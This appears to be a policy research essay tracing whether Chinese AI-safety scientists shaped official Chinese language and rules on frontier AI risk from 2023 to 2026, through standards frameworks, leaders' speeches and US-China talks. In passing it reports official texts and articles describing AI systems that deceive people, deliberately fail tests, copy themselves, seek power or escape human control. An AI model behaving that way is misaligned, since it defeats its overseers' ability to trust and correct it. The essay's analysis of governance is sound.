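Chinese ambassador Zhang Jun used similar language at a UN Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023. He compared the technology to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to statements MIRI collected. He also said that the world must prevent risks beyond human control. Zeng Yi briefed the same meeting and warned of human extinction.

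Zeng could have influenced Ambassador Zhang, but diplomats usually prepare such speeches in advance. Zhang also called for preventing "autonomous machine killing", which suggests another source for his wording. UN diplomats had been arguing for years about how to keep weapons under human control, a debate that did not depend on a theory of superintelligence.

In October 2023, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of the principles China wanted other countries to adopt. In it, the drafters called for ensuring that AI always remains under human control, and then for AI that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust (可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖). The same four terms appear in the same order in the principles that Xue's committee published in 2019. The drafters almost certainly took the wording from the committee's work, either directly or through someone who had read it.

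The initiative is weaker evidence that the scientists' later campaign influenced official language. The foreign ministry had published it by 20 October, a few days before Yao, Xue and their Western co-authors released their preprint on extreme risks. If experts shaped the initiative, they probably did so through routine committee work rather than through the international statements that made some of them famous.

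Chinese leaders then used the idea repeatedly, from Li Qiang's speech at Davos in January 2024 to Xi Jinping's at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In November 2024, Xi also agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### An old formula beside a new phrase

These later uses do not prove that the leaders had adopted the scientists' fears, because the party had long wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Xi used this phrase in 2018, just after asking officials to study AI's potential risks and to protect the people's interests and national security. *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, was still quoting his words in June 2026, in an article on how AI was changing national security. An official who knew the phrase could easily have read "human control" as another way of stating the same aim.

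The 2023 initiative used both expressions, calling for human control and for AI to become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The two expressions may have been meant to differ, or the initiative may simply have included all the accepted phrases.

State media later blurred the distinction further. Two days after Xi's speech in July 2026, Xinhua published a commentary that explained his call for AI to be a "trusted tool" as a call for it to be safe, reliable and controllable. Most of the dangers it described were familiar, such as biased algorithms, people seeing only information that suits them, and the misuse of personal data. But the writers also warned that AI could get out of control and turn against human welfare, which goes beyond the usual meaning of the 2018 formula.

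Xinhua credited the 2023 initiative to Xi's leadership and did not mention any scientists. This is weak evidence about who influenced it, since state media would probably have credited Xi no matter who supplied the wording.

A committee of experts wrote the phrase, and the leadership adopted it two years later. This does not show that the experts changed the leaders' minds. The phrase was easy to approve because it resembled an established slogan and did not oblige anyone to do anything.

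Ideas with no equivalent in party language are a better test of the scientists' influence. TC260's 2024 passage on AI systems that copy themselves and seek power is much closer to the scientists' red lines than to anything Xi said in 2018. TC260's drafters could have found these ideas in foreign research without speaking to anyone who signed the red lines, but they needed some contact with the field. The scientists' influence is therefore more plausible in technical documents than in leaders' speeches.

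### A seat at the international table

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit in November 2023 despite considerable controversy. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, and signed the declaration with 28 other parties. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Sheehan doubted that signing the declaration revealed much about what Chinese leaders believed. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would exclude China from making international rules. Signing kept China in the discussion whether or not its leaders shared the fears in the text. Sending a former researcher as delegate fits either explanation, since the government may have taken the science seriously or may have thought he would make a good impression.

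Julian Gewirtz, senior director for China at the US National Security Council under Biden, described a similar calculation in ChinaTalk. When the Americans first tried to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda, Beijing, unhappy about export controls and the growing competition over AI, gave them a "cold shoulder". Chinese officials later realised that the world expected the two countries to show leadership and that they had little to lose by discussing the subject. In his account, Beijing changed its position because of American persistence and concern for China's reputation, and Chinese scientists played no part.

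Dong Ting, a researcher at Fu Ying's Tsinghua centre, argued in *China Daily* in September 2025 that defining AI risk had become an international contest, in which countries and companies promoted accounts that suited their interests. Dong considered this contest a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology. But a government that saw risk in these terms would have good reason to adopt its scientists' vocabulary and send them to conferences, even if it thought they were exaggerating.

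Events in 2025 provide a partial test of whether Beijing was talking about AI's dangers mainly to satisfy Washington. The new Trump administration dismissed AI safety, and some of its senior officials mocked it, so Beijing could have stopped if it had been doing so mainly for that reason. Instead, Xi warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks that April, and TC260 wrote more about loss of control in September.

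Singer and colleagues noted that the American retreat also gave China a chance to lead. Diplomacy might therefore still explain speeches at international events, but it does not explain domestic emergency planning well, or Xi's closed-door remarks to the Politburo in January 2026.

### Chen Yixin's essay and the security explanation

The party's concern with security is much older than any of the joint statements. In May 2025, a month after the Politburo studied AI, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on national security. One heading is about putting political security first. The chapter on the government's security work begins with protecting the party's rule and the socialist system, and ends with making emerging fields safe and reliable.

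Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, applied similar priorities to AI in an essay published on 13 September 2026. Chen described six risks:

1. Political security. Hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026.
2. Cyberattack. AI is making it faster to find software flaws and write malicious code, and some countries and organisations can now automate complex attacks.
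3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign spies use AI to collect data, and Chinese users expose sensitive information by entering it into foreign products.
4. Technological monopoly. Some countries use export controls and blacklists to hold others back.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can increase bias, automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility, and the law is falling behind.
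6. War. AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a central one, as in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

Loss of control is not one of the six. Chen came closest to it when he discussed open-source agents such as OpenClaw, but there he worried about outsiders taking remote control of users' devices.

Nothing in this list requires advice from a scientist who fears human extinction. Chen began with Xi's instructions and the party's doctrine on national security. He called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement" (Cowhig's translation, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). He also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two American models, as signs of a new stage in hacking. An intelligence service would have studied both models without prompting from Tsinghua.

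Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and their foreign colleagues had warned of the same danger in April 2026, in the London declaration that Tsinghua University published. But governments were already worried about Mythos that spring, so the scientists and the minister were probably responding to the same event. They also emphasised different attackers, with the scientists most concerned about criminals and terrorists and Chen writing about countries and organisations.

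The essay appeared in a magazine published by the CAC, according to China Daily. The next day, TC260, the CAC's standards committee, released version 3.0 of its safety framework. Within two days, the CAC had therefore published one account of AI risk that didn't mention deceptive or disobedient models and another that treated them as a current problem.

The CAC had also given its own list of dangers on 1 September, when Wang Lihong of its cybersecurity coordination bureau described five kinds of AI risk at a press conference, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The report's keywords include "agents", "permissions" and "loss of control" (失控).

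Security officials could therefore have produced most of China's AI policy, including its growing attention to cyberattacks, without help from the scientists who signed the joint statements. They are less likely to have thought of a model deliberately failing a test. Someone had to follow research on AI behaviour and explain to the drafters why it mattered, and China's specialists in the subject mostly work in universities, state laboratories and ministry think tanks.

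### Shocks from abroad

ChatGPT drew Chinese officials' attention to AI, but not immediately to frontier risk. Their main regulatory response, the generative AI rule of 2023, mostly controlled content. Singer and colleagues note that the final version was less restrictive than the draft and gave equal weight to development and safety.

The American models of 2026 had a more direct effect on the debate about safety. In May, Sheehan described Mythos to ChinaTalk as a bomb that had scrambled the equation. Some of his contacts thought Chinese officials saw it as the kind of cybersecurity problem they already knew how to handle, while others found the officials badly shaken.

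By September, there was clearer evidence that Beijing was alarmed. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported that the hacking ability of the best models was changing how Beijing saw the dangers. A small team in California had recently said it had used AI to build a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most important app. Such a threat could frighten Chinese officials without any argument about the distant future.

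In the May interview, Sheehan said that Chinese thinking had changed "largely in response to the development of the technology". He also gave some credit to groups within China that had promoted the issue and gained some traction with the leadership. This explanation gives the experts less credit than his 2024 account did, and it fits the evidence better.

But the shocks of 2026 came too late to explain where the vocabulary came from. Xi warned of technology getting out of control in January, before Anthropic revealed Mythos, and TC260 had already described loss of control in 2024 and 2025. Most likely, experts had already introduced the ideas into technical and advisory documents by the time foreign models made officials want to use them.

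Officials were also selective about what they used. In February 2026, People's Daily (2026) published an interview in which Zeng said that current methods of training AI with human feedback would probably not work on a superintelligence. He thought it better to slow down a little than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. The interviewer, a commentator at the newspaper, himself raised the possibility of loss of control. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts in English and introduced them with an open letter calling for a temporary ban on superintelligence.

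The party newspaper's decision to publish this is good evidence that such warnings were acceptable, but not that leaders accepted the remedy. Seven months later, Beijing was issuing its own warnings about AI while dismissing American calls to slow its development, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

The interview also shows why shared phrases reveal little about whether scientists persuaded officials or the reverse. Zeng praised the 2023 initiative and recommended it to the world, although scientists on his own committee had helped create its language. Experts in China also have good reason to quote the leadership, since official wording makes an alarming argument safer to publish.

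### Where the analysts disagree

Analysts who read the same statements have reached very different conclusions, partly because they ask different questions. Sheehan and Singer mainly ask whether concern about frontier risk is growing in China. The China Media Project focuses more on what the authorities enforce. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, asks whether Beijing would keep an agreement. MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, looks for signs that an agreement is possible.

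Singer saw the December 2024 safety commitments as a "surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers. Alex Colville of the China Media Project thought the consensus was partly imagined. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the CAC's standard for generative AI. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write sample questions that test whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. Colville concluded that the companies probably understood "AI safety" in the same way.

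This is a strong argument about enforcement, but the companies could have meant both things. Sheehan and Singer have themselves predicted that political content will remain the main concern, and Singer and colleagues describe the people behind CnAISDA as a minority within Chinese AI policy, so the two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Colville was also writing in 2025, before TC260 added risks to human survival to its governing principles. But nobody has to test a chatbot for those risks before releasing it, which supports his argument.

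Colville mentions that two scientists who contributed to the standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He presents this as a reason to take the standard seriously as a guide to Chinese thinking. This overlap also suggests how ideas about frontier risk could reach a regulator.

Shortly before Xi and President Trump met in May 2026, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on safety in good faith. His best evidence is the only official American-Chinese meeting on AI under Biden, held in 2024. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He believes China sees such talks as a way to get technology and sees limits on AI as a form of arms control, which it has long distrusted.

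MIRI's July 2026 memo gives the opposite impression by collecting encouraging statements from Chinese officials and experts. Xi's warning about loss of control, which the memo lists first, strengthens the case considerably. McGuire wrote before that speech, but he would probably answer that none of the statements required China to sacrifice anything. Even the agreement on nuclear weapons, which both he and MIRI welcome, did not require either country to give up any progress in AI.

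MIRI's method makes it hard to answer him. A list of encouraging quotations can show that Chinese officials are willing to say such things, but the memo leaves out the statements and decisions that point the other way, such as the diplomats' behaviour in 2024.

McGuire writes that China had long sought a dialogue on AI safety, but Gewirtz, who served in the same administration, remembers the Americans pushing for one and the Chinese resisting. Sheehan also thought the Americans were behind the renewed interest in talks in May 2026. If they are right, China can hardly have planned the talks as a way to get chips, though its diplomats may have used them for that once they agreed to attend.

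Chinese leaders may sincerely worry about losing control of AI and still refuse any limit that leaves the United States ahead, so bad faith in negotiations would not prove that the fear is false. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A leader who believed both this saying and the scientists' warnings would talk about the danger, improve domestic monitoring and reject a pause, which is roughly what Xi has done.

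McGuire also thinks China would negotiate seriously if it saw American AI as a profound threat and had little hope of catching up, or if an AI disaster frightened it as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow. Scientific advice has no role in this theory. Chen's alarm about American models gives some support to the first part.

### Sources with a stake in the answer

Some of the best-informed sources took part in the events they describe. Concordia AI has done more than almost anyone to find and translate Chinese documents on frontier risk. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai IDAIS statement in 2025, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng helped write the International AI Safety Report led by Yoshua Bengio. Concordia AI also wrote a risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it benefits if people believe that Chinese safety work is serious and influential.

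This matters more for Concordia AI's guesses about why officials acted than for its summaries of published standards, which anyone can check against the Chinese text. Its newsletters have also often reported that a document did not mention loss of control. Readers may not know of its involvement. AFP, for example, introduced Tse only as the head of a consultancy focused on AI safety.

In that interview, however, Tse did not credit the scientists for Beijing's growing concern. He attributed it to jumps in AI capability, incidents that served as warning shots, and the worrying pace at which AI was automating its own development. He also said that Beijing sees AI as very useful and ultimately manageable, like electricity or the car. These remarks are more convincing because they do little to promote his own influence.

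The Carnegie Endowment is also less detached than an ordinary think tank, since it hosted the 2025 workshop in Shanghai with Concordia AI and the Tsinghua institutes of Xue and Fu. Sheehan commented on drafts of the CnAISDA study by Singer and colleagues, so their agreement should not count as two independent findings. Any interviewees who had helped build CnAISDA would also have had a reason to describe it as a victory for people like themselves. MIRI cites both Carnegie and Concordia AI, which makes the evidence look broader than it is.

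The sceptics have commitments too. McGuire wants much tighter export controls, and his case would be weaker if China were negotiating sincerely. The China Media Project studies propaganda and censorship, so it is likely to notice them first. Neither fact makes their evidence wrong, but they had no more access than anyone else to the meetings where Chinese officials chose their words.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

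The drafting history of the Global AI Governance Initiative would be the most useful record. The drafts would show when the phrase about human control entered the text, and margin comments might show who proposed it. If the foreign ministry took it from the 2021 norms on the advice of Xue or a colleague, the case that scientists influenced the language would be much stronger. If a diplomat added it from a paper on autonomous weapons, the best-documented example of their influence would be largely undermined.

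Internal reports would help establish whether scientists influenced the later speeches. Chinese institutes send memos to the leadership, and leaders sometimes write instructions on them. A Tsinghua memo on loss of control, with a note from Xi or Ding Xuexiang ordering a ministry to act, would be better evidence than any number of similar phrases. The text of Zheng Nanning's Politburo lecture would also be valuable, particularly alongside drafts of Xi's remarks written before and after the lecture.

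Interviews could settle part of the question sooner. Sheehan has already asked people involved in TC260's second framework what its passages on safety meant, and they told him that safety was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. A researcher could ask the same people which papers they had read, who suggested the passages on self-replication and deception, and whether anyone tried to remove them. The researcher would need to ask this before mentioning Yao or Xue, because officials might agree out of politeness that such eminent scientists had been influential.

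The researcher would also need to interview officials with no connection to the safety community, especially in the foreign ministry and the Ministry of State Security. If these officials independently named the same experts, the rival explanations would be much less convincing. If they had never heard of the red lines, the scientists' influence probably stopped at the technical committees.

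## Did China follow the Western rise and fall?

Scientists who feared a catastrophe from AI quickly gained influence in Britain and the United States in 2023, but lost much of it in Washington in early 2025. Chinese officials did not retreat, and wrote more about frontier risk in 2025 than they had before. However, they had less to abandon because they had done much less about it than the Americans.

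### The Western timeline

The Western high point came in one week. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The Bletchley summit opened two days later, and Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at about the same time.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 11 February, Vice-President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

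The Western fall happened mostly in American federal policy, and only the repeal ended a legal duty. The British institute continued to test frontier models. Ministers removed bias and free speech from its remit, which if anything left it more focused on severe dangers. The American centre kept the job of evaluating whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The European Union's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California enacted a law on frontier models the next month.

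Chinese officials could not have copied Britain's name change from "safety" to "security", because *anquan* means both. A fair comparison therefore has to look at which dangers officials name and which duties they impose.

China could have followed the Western pattern, with a peak in 2023 or 2024 and a fall in early 2025, or followed it later, with the fall still to come. Alternatively, experts' access, official wording and binding rules could all have grown a little each year from a low base, or the wording could have grown while the rules stayed the same.

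### Conference forums and research papers

Trends are easiest to measure in what Chinese experts discussed and published. Concordia AI counted 10 forums on AI safety and governance among the 133 at WAIC in 2023, and 15 among 107 in 2024. The share rose from about 8% to 14%, partly because the conference had fewer forums overall. If the total had stayed at 133, the 2024 share would have been 11%.

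In July 2025, Concordia AI found 16 such forums in a programme of more than 100. The organisers had had time to drop the subject after Vance's speech five months earlier, but they kept it at about the same level and gave safety one of the conference's main sessions for the first time.

Research by Chinese institutions grew faster, from about seven papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 to 18 a month in 2024, according to Concordia AI, whose database begins in April 2023. Most of the increase had come by May 2024, when Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months. Output was then fairly steady for the rest of the year, and Concordia AI suggested that interest might have levelled off after its sharp rise following ChatGPT.

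By contrast, its count of key research groups rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December, and the number of company laboratories among them rose from two to five. But a group qualifies once one of its researchers has led at least three papers in the database, so more groups will qualify as the database grows, even if nobody works any faster.

These counts measure attention among researchers and conference organisers, not access, uptake or effect, since a professor can publish a paper or chair a forum without any official listening. They also lack a good baseline. Chinese AI research was growing as a whole, so safety's share of it may have risen much less than the number of safety papers.

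The papers' subject matter is also a problem, because most dealt with alignment or robustness, which includes training models on human feedback and stopping users from tricking them into forbidden answers. Chinese companies need such work to sell a chatbot and get it past the CAC, so some of this research would have happened even if nobody in China had worried about catastrophe.

The results also depend on which conference is counted. At the Zhongguancun Forum, a government-backed technology conference in Beijing, Concordia AI found no safety forums among the six on AI in 2023 or the seven in 2024. At the World Internet Conference, it found none in 2023, when there was only one AI forum, and two out of four in 2024. WAIC is the largest of these samples, but Concordia AI hosts a safety forum there and decides which other forums count, so its WAIC figure is not entirely independent.

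The paper counts also end in mid-December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so they cannot show whether the company's success drew researchers away from safety.

### Access, uptake and effect, year by year

The table sorts the main Chinese developments from 2023 to 2025 into the three categories. The last column excludes rules that deal only with content.

| Year | Access | Uptake | Effect on frontier risk |
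|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Seats on the science ministry's committee | Xi's global initiative calls for human control; China signs the Bletchley Declaration | None known |
| 2024 | Officials hear the Beijing red lines in person | Third Plenum clause; first TC260 framework describes self-replication and power seeking | Voluntary company commitments |
| 2025 | Zheng Nanning lectures the Politburo; Geoffrey Hinton meets one of its members | Xi speaks of "unprecedented" risks; second TC260 framework says more about loss of control | A safety institute without testing powers; a legal amendment without new duties |

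Access probably improved, although a committee seat and a meeting with a visiting Nobel laureate are hard to compare. It certainly did not collapse in 2025, when American scientists who had worked with the Biden administration were losing theirs.

Uptake grew more clearly, and Concordia AI recorded that in 2024 it also spread to state media and company leaders. That July, Xinhua published an article on AI agents that might deceive people, get round safety measures and escape human control. In November, *People's Daily* gave a full page to three expert essays on overseeing AI. At a BAAI conference in June, the chief executive of the start-up Baichuan compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. None of these statements was binding, but two years earlier it would have been hard to find so many establishment figures in China saying such things.

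The growth was not uniform. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank and one of the institutions closest to the rule-writers, covered both loss of control and AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in reports from late 2024. Its long safety report of November 2025 was a step back, because it left out the weapons and gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

Companies meanwhile registered 238 generative AI services with China's national authorities in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Unlike the Trump administration, the Chinese government had not lost interest in regulating AI, but its regulators were focused on the content chatbots produced.

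The nearest Chinese equivalent to Trump's repeal of a rule already in force was the stalling of a national AI law that had only been planned. The State Council's work plan still listed the law as "under preparation" in May 2024, but in July a legislative official signalled that China would legislate on AI incrementally. That was four months before the American election and six months before DeepSeek's breakthrough, so neither can have started the delay.

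### The DeepSeek moment

If Chinese scientists were going to lose access to policymaking, early 2025 was the most likely time, because China now had a developer that could compete with the best American laboratories and the American government was no longer urging caution. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang that day, and Xi received him and other entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February.

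The first meeting was probably not a reward for R1, which had been released only hours earlier. Xi's meeting came after R1 had alarmed American investors and delighted the Chinese public, so it is better evidence of what the leadership valued. Any official considering new duties for AI developers that month would have noticed that Xi was encouraging private companies to invest and innovate.

The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese policy changed after R1. Officials gave higher priority to using AI for economic growth, spreading it through the country, and doing without foreign technology. But they also talked more concretely about catastrophic risk and the need to manage it with other countries.

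Officials mostly promoted AI and warned of its dangers in different documents. The premier's 2025 work report promoted large models without mentioning safety, while that year's emergency plan, Politburo summary and TC260 framework all treated AI as a source of danger. The economic and security documents therefore give opposite impressions of whether China followed the Western fall.

WAIC that July was between the two. The conference issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Some were quite specific, including shared platforms for safety tests whose results other countries would recognise, a system for exchanging information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. Concordia AI cautioned that the plan was issued in the name of the conference, not the central government, and that no public body was responsible for carrying it out.

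Some of the language on safety also became weaker. Ministers and delegates from more than 30 countries met at WAIC, as they had in 2024, but the official account focused on cooperation with developing countries and put less emphasis on safety. The companies' revised voluntary commitments included a broader promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but did not specify those risks and dropped the original's references to AI agents and robots.

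The AI+ plan, which the State Council issued in late August 2025, is the best test because its whole purpose was to get people using AI. It aimed for more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation.

Safety is the last of eight supporting measures in the plan. The paragraph on it lists opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination as risks, and calls for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The wording on these systems is close to what Xi had told the Politburo four months earlier. The State Council also promised to "optimise" (优化) safety assessments and the filing system, which could mean stricter checks or less paperwork.

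So mild safety language survived even in the document whose drafters had the most reason to omit it. The plan sets a target for adoption but none for safety. It also calls for very rapid adoption of agents, the systems most likely to acquire permissions or resources that nobody meant to give them.

### Testing the four patterns

China did not follow the Western decline in 2025. On the day Vance dismissed AI risk in Paris, CnAISDA launched there with a document about catastrophic risk. Chinese leaders and standards officials said more about the danger over the following months.

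This persistence need not mean that Chinese scientists had more influence than Western ones. The American fall began with the election of a president who wanted to undo his predecessor's work, and an executive order is easy to undo. Xi had no predecessor's AI policy to repeal, and the Third Plenum decision behind the safety clause runs until 2029. Chinese officials also had little reason to abandon language that cost companies almost nothing.

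A slow rise describes Chinese scientists' access to policymaking and the uptake of their ideas from 2023 to 2025 reasonably well, but their effect on policy stayed flat. At the end of 2025, developers in China still had no binding duty to test a model for loss of control or for help with weapons.

Rules take time, and China's own record gives a rough idea of how much. The party's 2020 call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes led to binding rules on both within two years. The Third Plenum clause had not led to a comparable rule on frontier risk by the end of 2025, after 17 months, or by the autumn of 2026, after more than two years. Loss of control is harder to regulate than a recommendation feed, but the delay is now hard to explain as normal procedure.

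In 2026, Chinese regulators were able to move faster on children's emotional attachment to chatbots than on runaway AI agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a final, binding regulation on AI companions that bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. Regulators softened several other requirements before issuing it. In the same period, a major standards body published a 90-page report on AI agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards.

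Even so, in 2026 agencies issued guidelines on agents, a scientist concerned about frontier risk took charge of TC260's safety group, and some companies became more careful about releasing models with strong hacking abilities. These developments could be the start of a slow rise in effect, about two years after the rise in language began.

The delayed curve, in which China follows the Western rise and fall later, is the hardest pattern to reject because the fall may not have happened yet. For it to happen, Chinese leaders would have to lose interest in frontier AI risk as their own models improved. So far they have become more explicit about loss of control as Chinese developers have come closer to the frontier. An early sign of a fall would be a new TC260 framework that removed the passages on deception and human survival, or another economic plan with adoption targets and no safety paragraph.

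### Talks with Washington

China's dealings with the United States in 2026 offer a further check, because talks with a rival demand more than speeches do. By then, the two governments had held only one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Concordia AI thinks the meeting may have covered catastrophic misuse and loss of control, since the director of the American safety institute took part. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting stalled. They want future delegations to combine senior officials with real technical experts, and to exchange good practice without negotiating a treaty.

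Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and the presidents agreed to start official talks on AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the planned "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. However, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* listed AI among the critical issues that received only "a light touch".

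Bessent and Chinese officials also focused on different subjects. Concordia AI reported that Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. Preventing the spread of models is an awkward goal for China, whose companies release the weights of many of their best models. Xie's broader framing would let Chinese officials discuss safety without discussing those releases.

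Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges on the subject on 21 September, four months later, as part of trade consultations.

Xi made a state visit to Washington that week. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council kept "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed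 on the American term.

Chinese experts had publicly asked for something like the incident channel. On 12 May, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, called a sweeping agreement with Washington "unrealistic" and proposed four narrower steps: technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, joint or parallel exercises, discussions of terminology and risk, and a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. She worried that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a similar list that included crisis communication and early warning.

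By November, the governments had agreed on the channel, and Bessent expected them to exchange methods of testing models. Two of Xiao's four proposals had therefore entered official plans within six months. This match is closer than most of those between the scientists' red lines and party documents. Fu's centre had also co-hosted the 2025 workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination, so its staff had been working on the problem for some time.

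But rival powers have long used hotlines, and an American official could have thought of one without reading Xiao. American and British institutions had helped host the same workshop, so the idea could also have reached Beijing from Washington. The match makes it plausible that Chinese experts helped prepare their government to accept the channel, but it does not show that they came up with the idea.

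Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said the dialogue should help keep "human judgment firmly in command" and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests would coincide.

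The two governments then gave different accounts of the result. Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding between Xi and Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no military agreement. It has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for the countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

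Chinese summaries often leave out specific remarks, so Bessent may be right. But an agreement that only one government has described is weak evidence of a new commitment, particularly when nobody has explained how either country would check the other's weapons.

Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentioned that the November round of the dialogue had taken place. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society analysts had warned that leaders' support would produce "a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

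On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Xi still asked for coordination on AI safety. That request alone does not refute McGuire's argument that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, since Xi also had trade and Taiwan to discuss and was unlikely to cancel a summit over chips. As in the previous three years, leaders endorsed AI safety more firmly, but the practical arrangements remained limited.

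### The call for a slowdown

Beijing's rejection of an AI slowdown proposed in September 2026 might look like the start of a fall. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The Associated Press's *China rejects Anthropic CEO’s call to curb its AI development* (2026) reports his prediction that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down.

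Amodei thought a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. But in the same essay, he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The timing was also bad, because a few days earlier three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of American models.

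Guo, the foreign ministry spokesperson, responded on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) records that he also called for open and inclusive development. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

The American calls to slow down that Rao described Beijing as dismissing came from company executives, not the American government. Trump had played down these calls the day before Guo spoke, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and neither government supported a slowdown.

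Amodei was also asking China to slow down while the United States kept its advantage in chips, and few governments would accept that from a rival. Beijing's response is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to a deal that slowed both countries equally and relaxed the chip restrictions. Nobody with the authority to offer such a deal had done so.

On the same day as Guo's remarks, TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework, whose governing principles now included risks to human survival. So the foreign ministry's complaint about fear-mongering was not a general ban on discussing catastrophe. Less than two weeks later, Xi agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel.

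No Chinese leader had ever supported a slowdown, so Beijing's rejection of one was not a retreat. Several of the scientists had come closer in their 2024 *Science* paper, where they asked governments to be ready to halt development. The response to Amodei is better evidence of how little their advice had influenced China's leaders by 2026 than of any decline since 2025.

### A temporary fall in Washington

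The American retreat was partly temporary. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) says the Trump administration initially opposed restrictions on frontier developers, arguing that the United States had to compete with China. It identifies the turning point as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026, about 15 months after Trump had revoked Biden's order. The following month, Bessent was talking about a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors.

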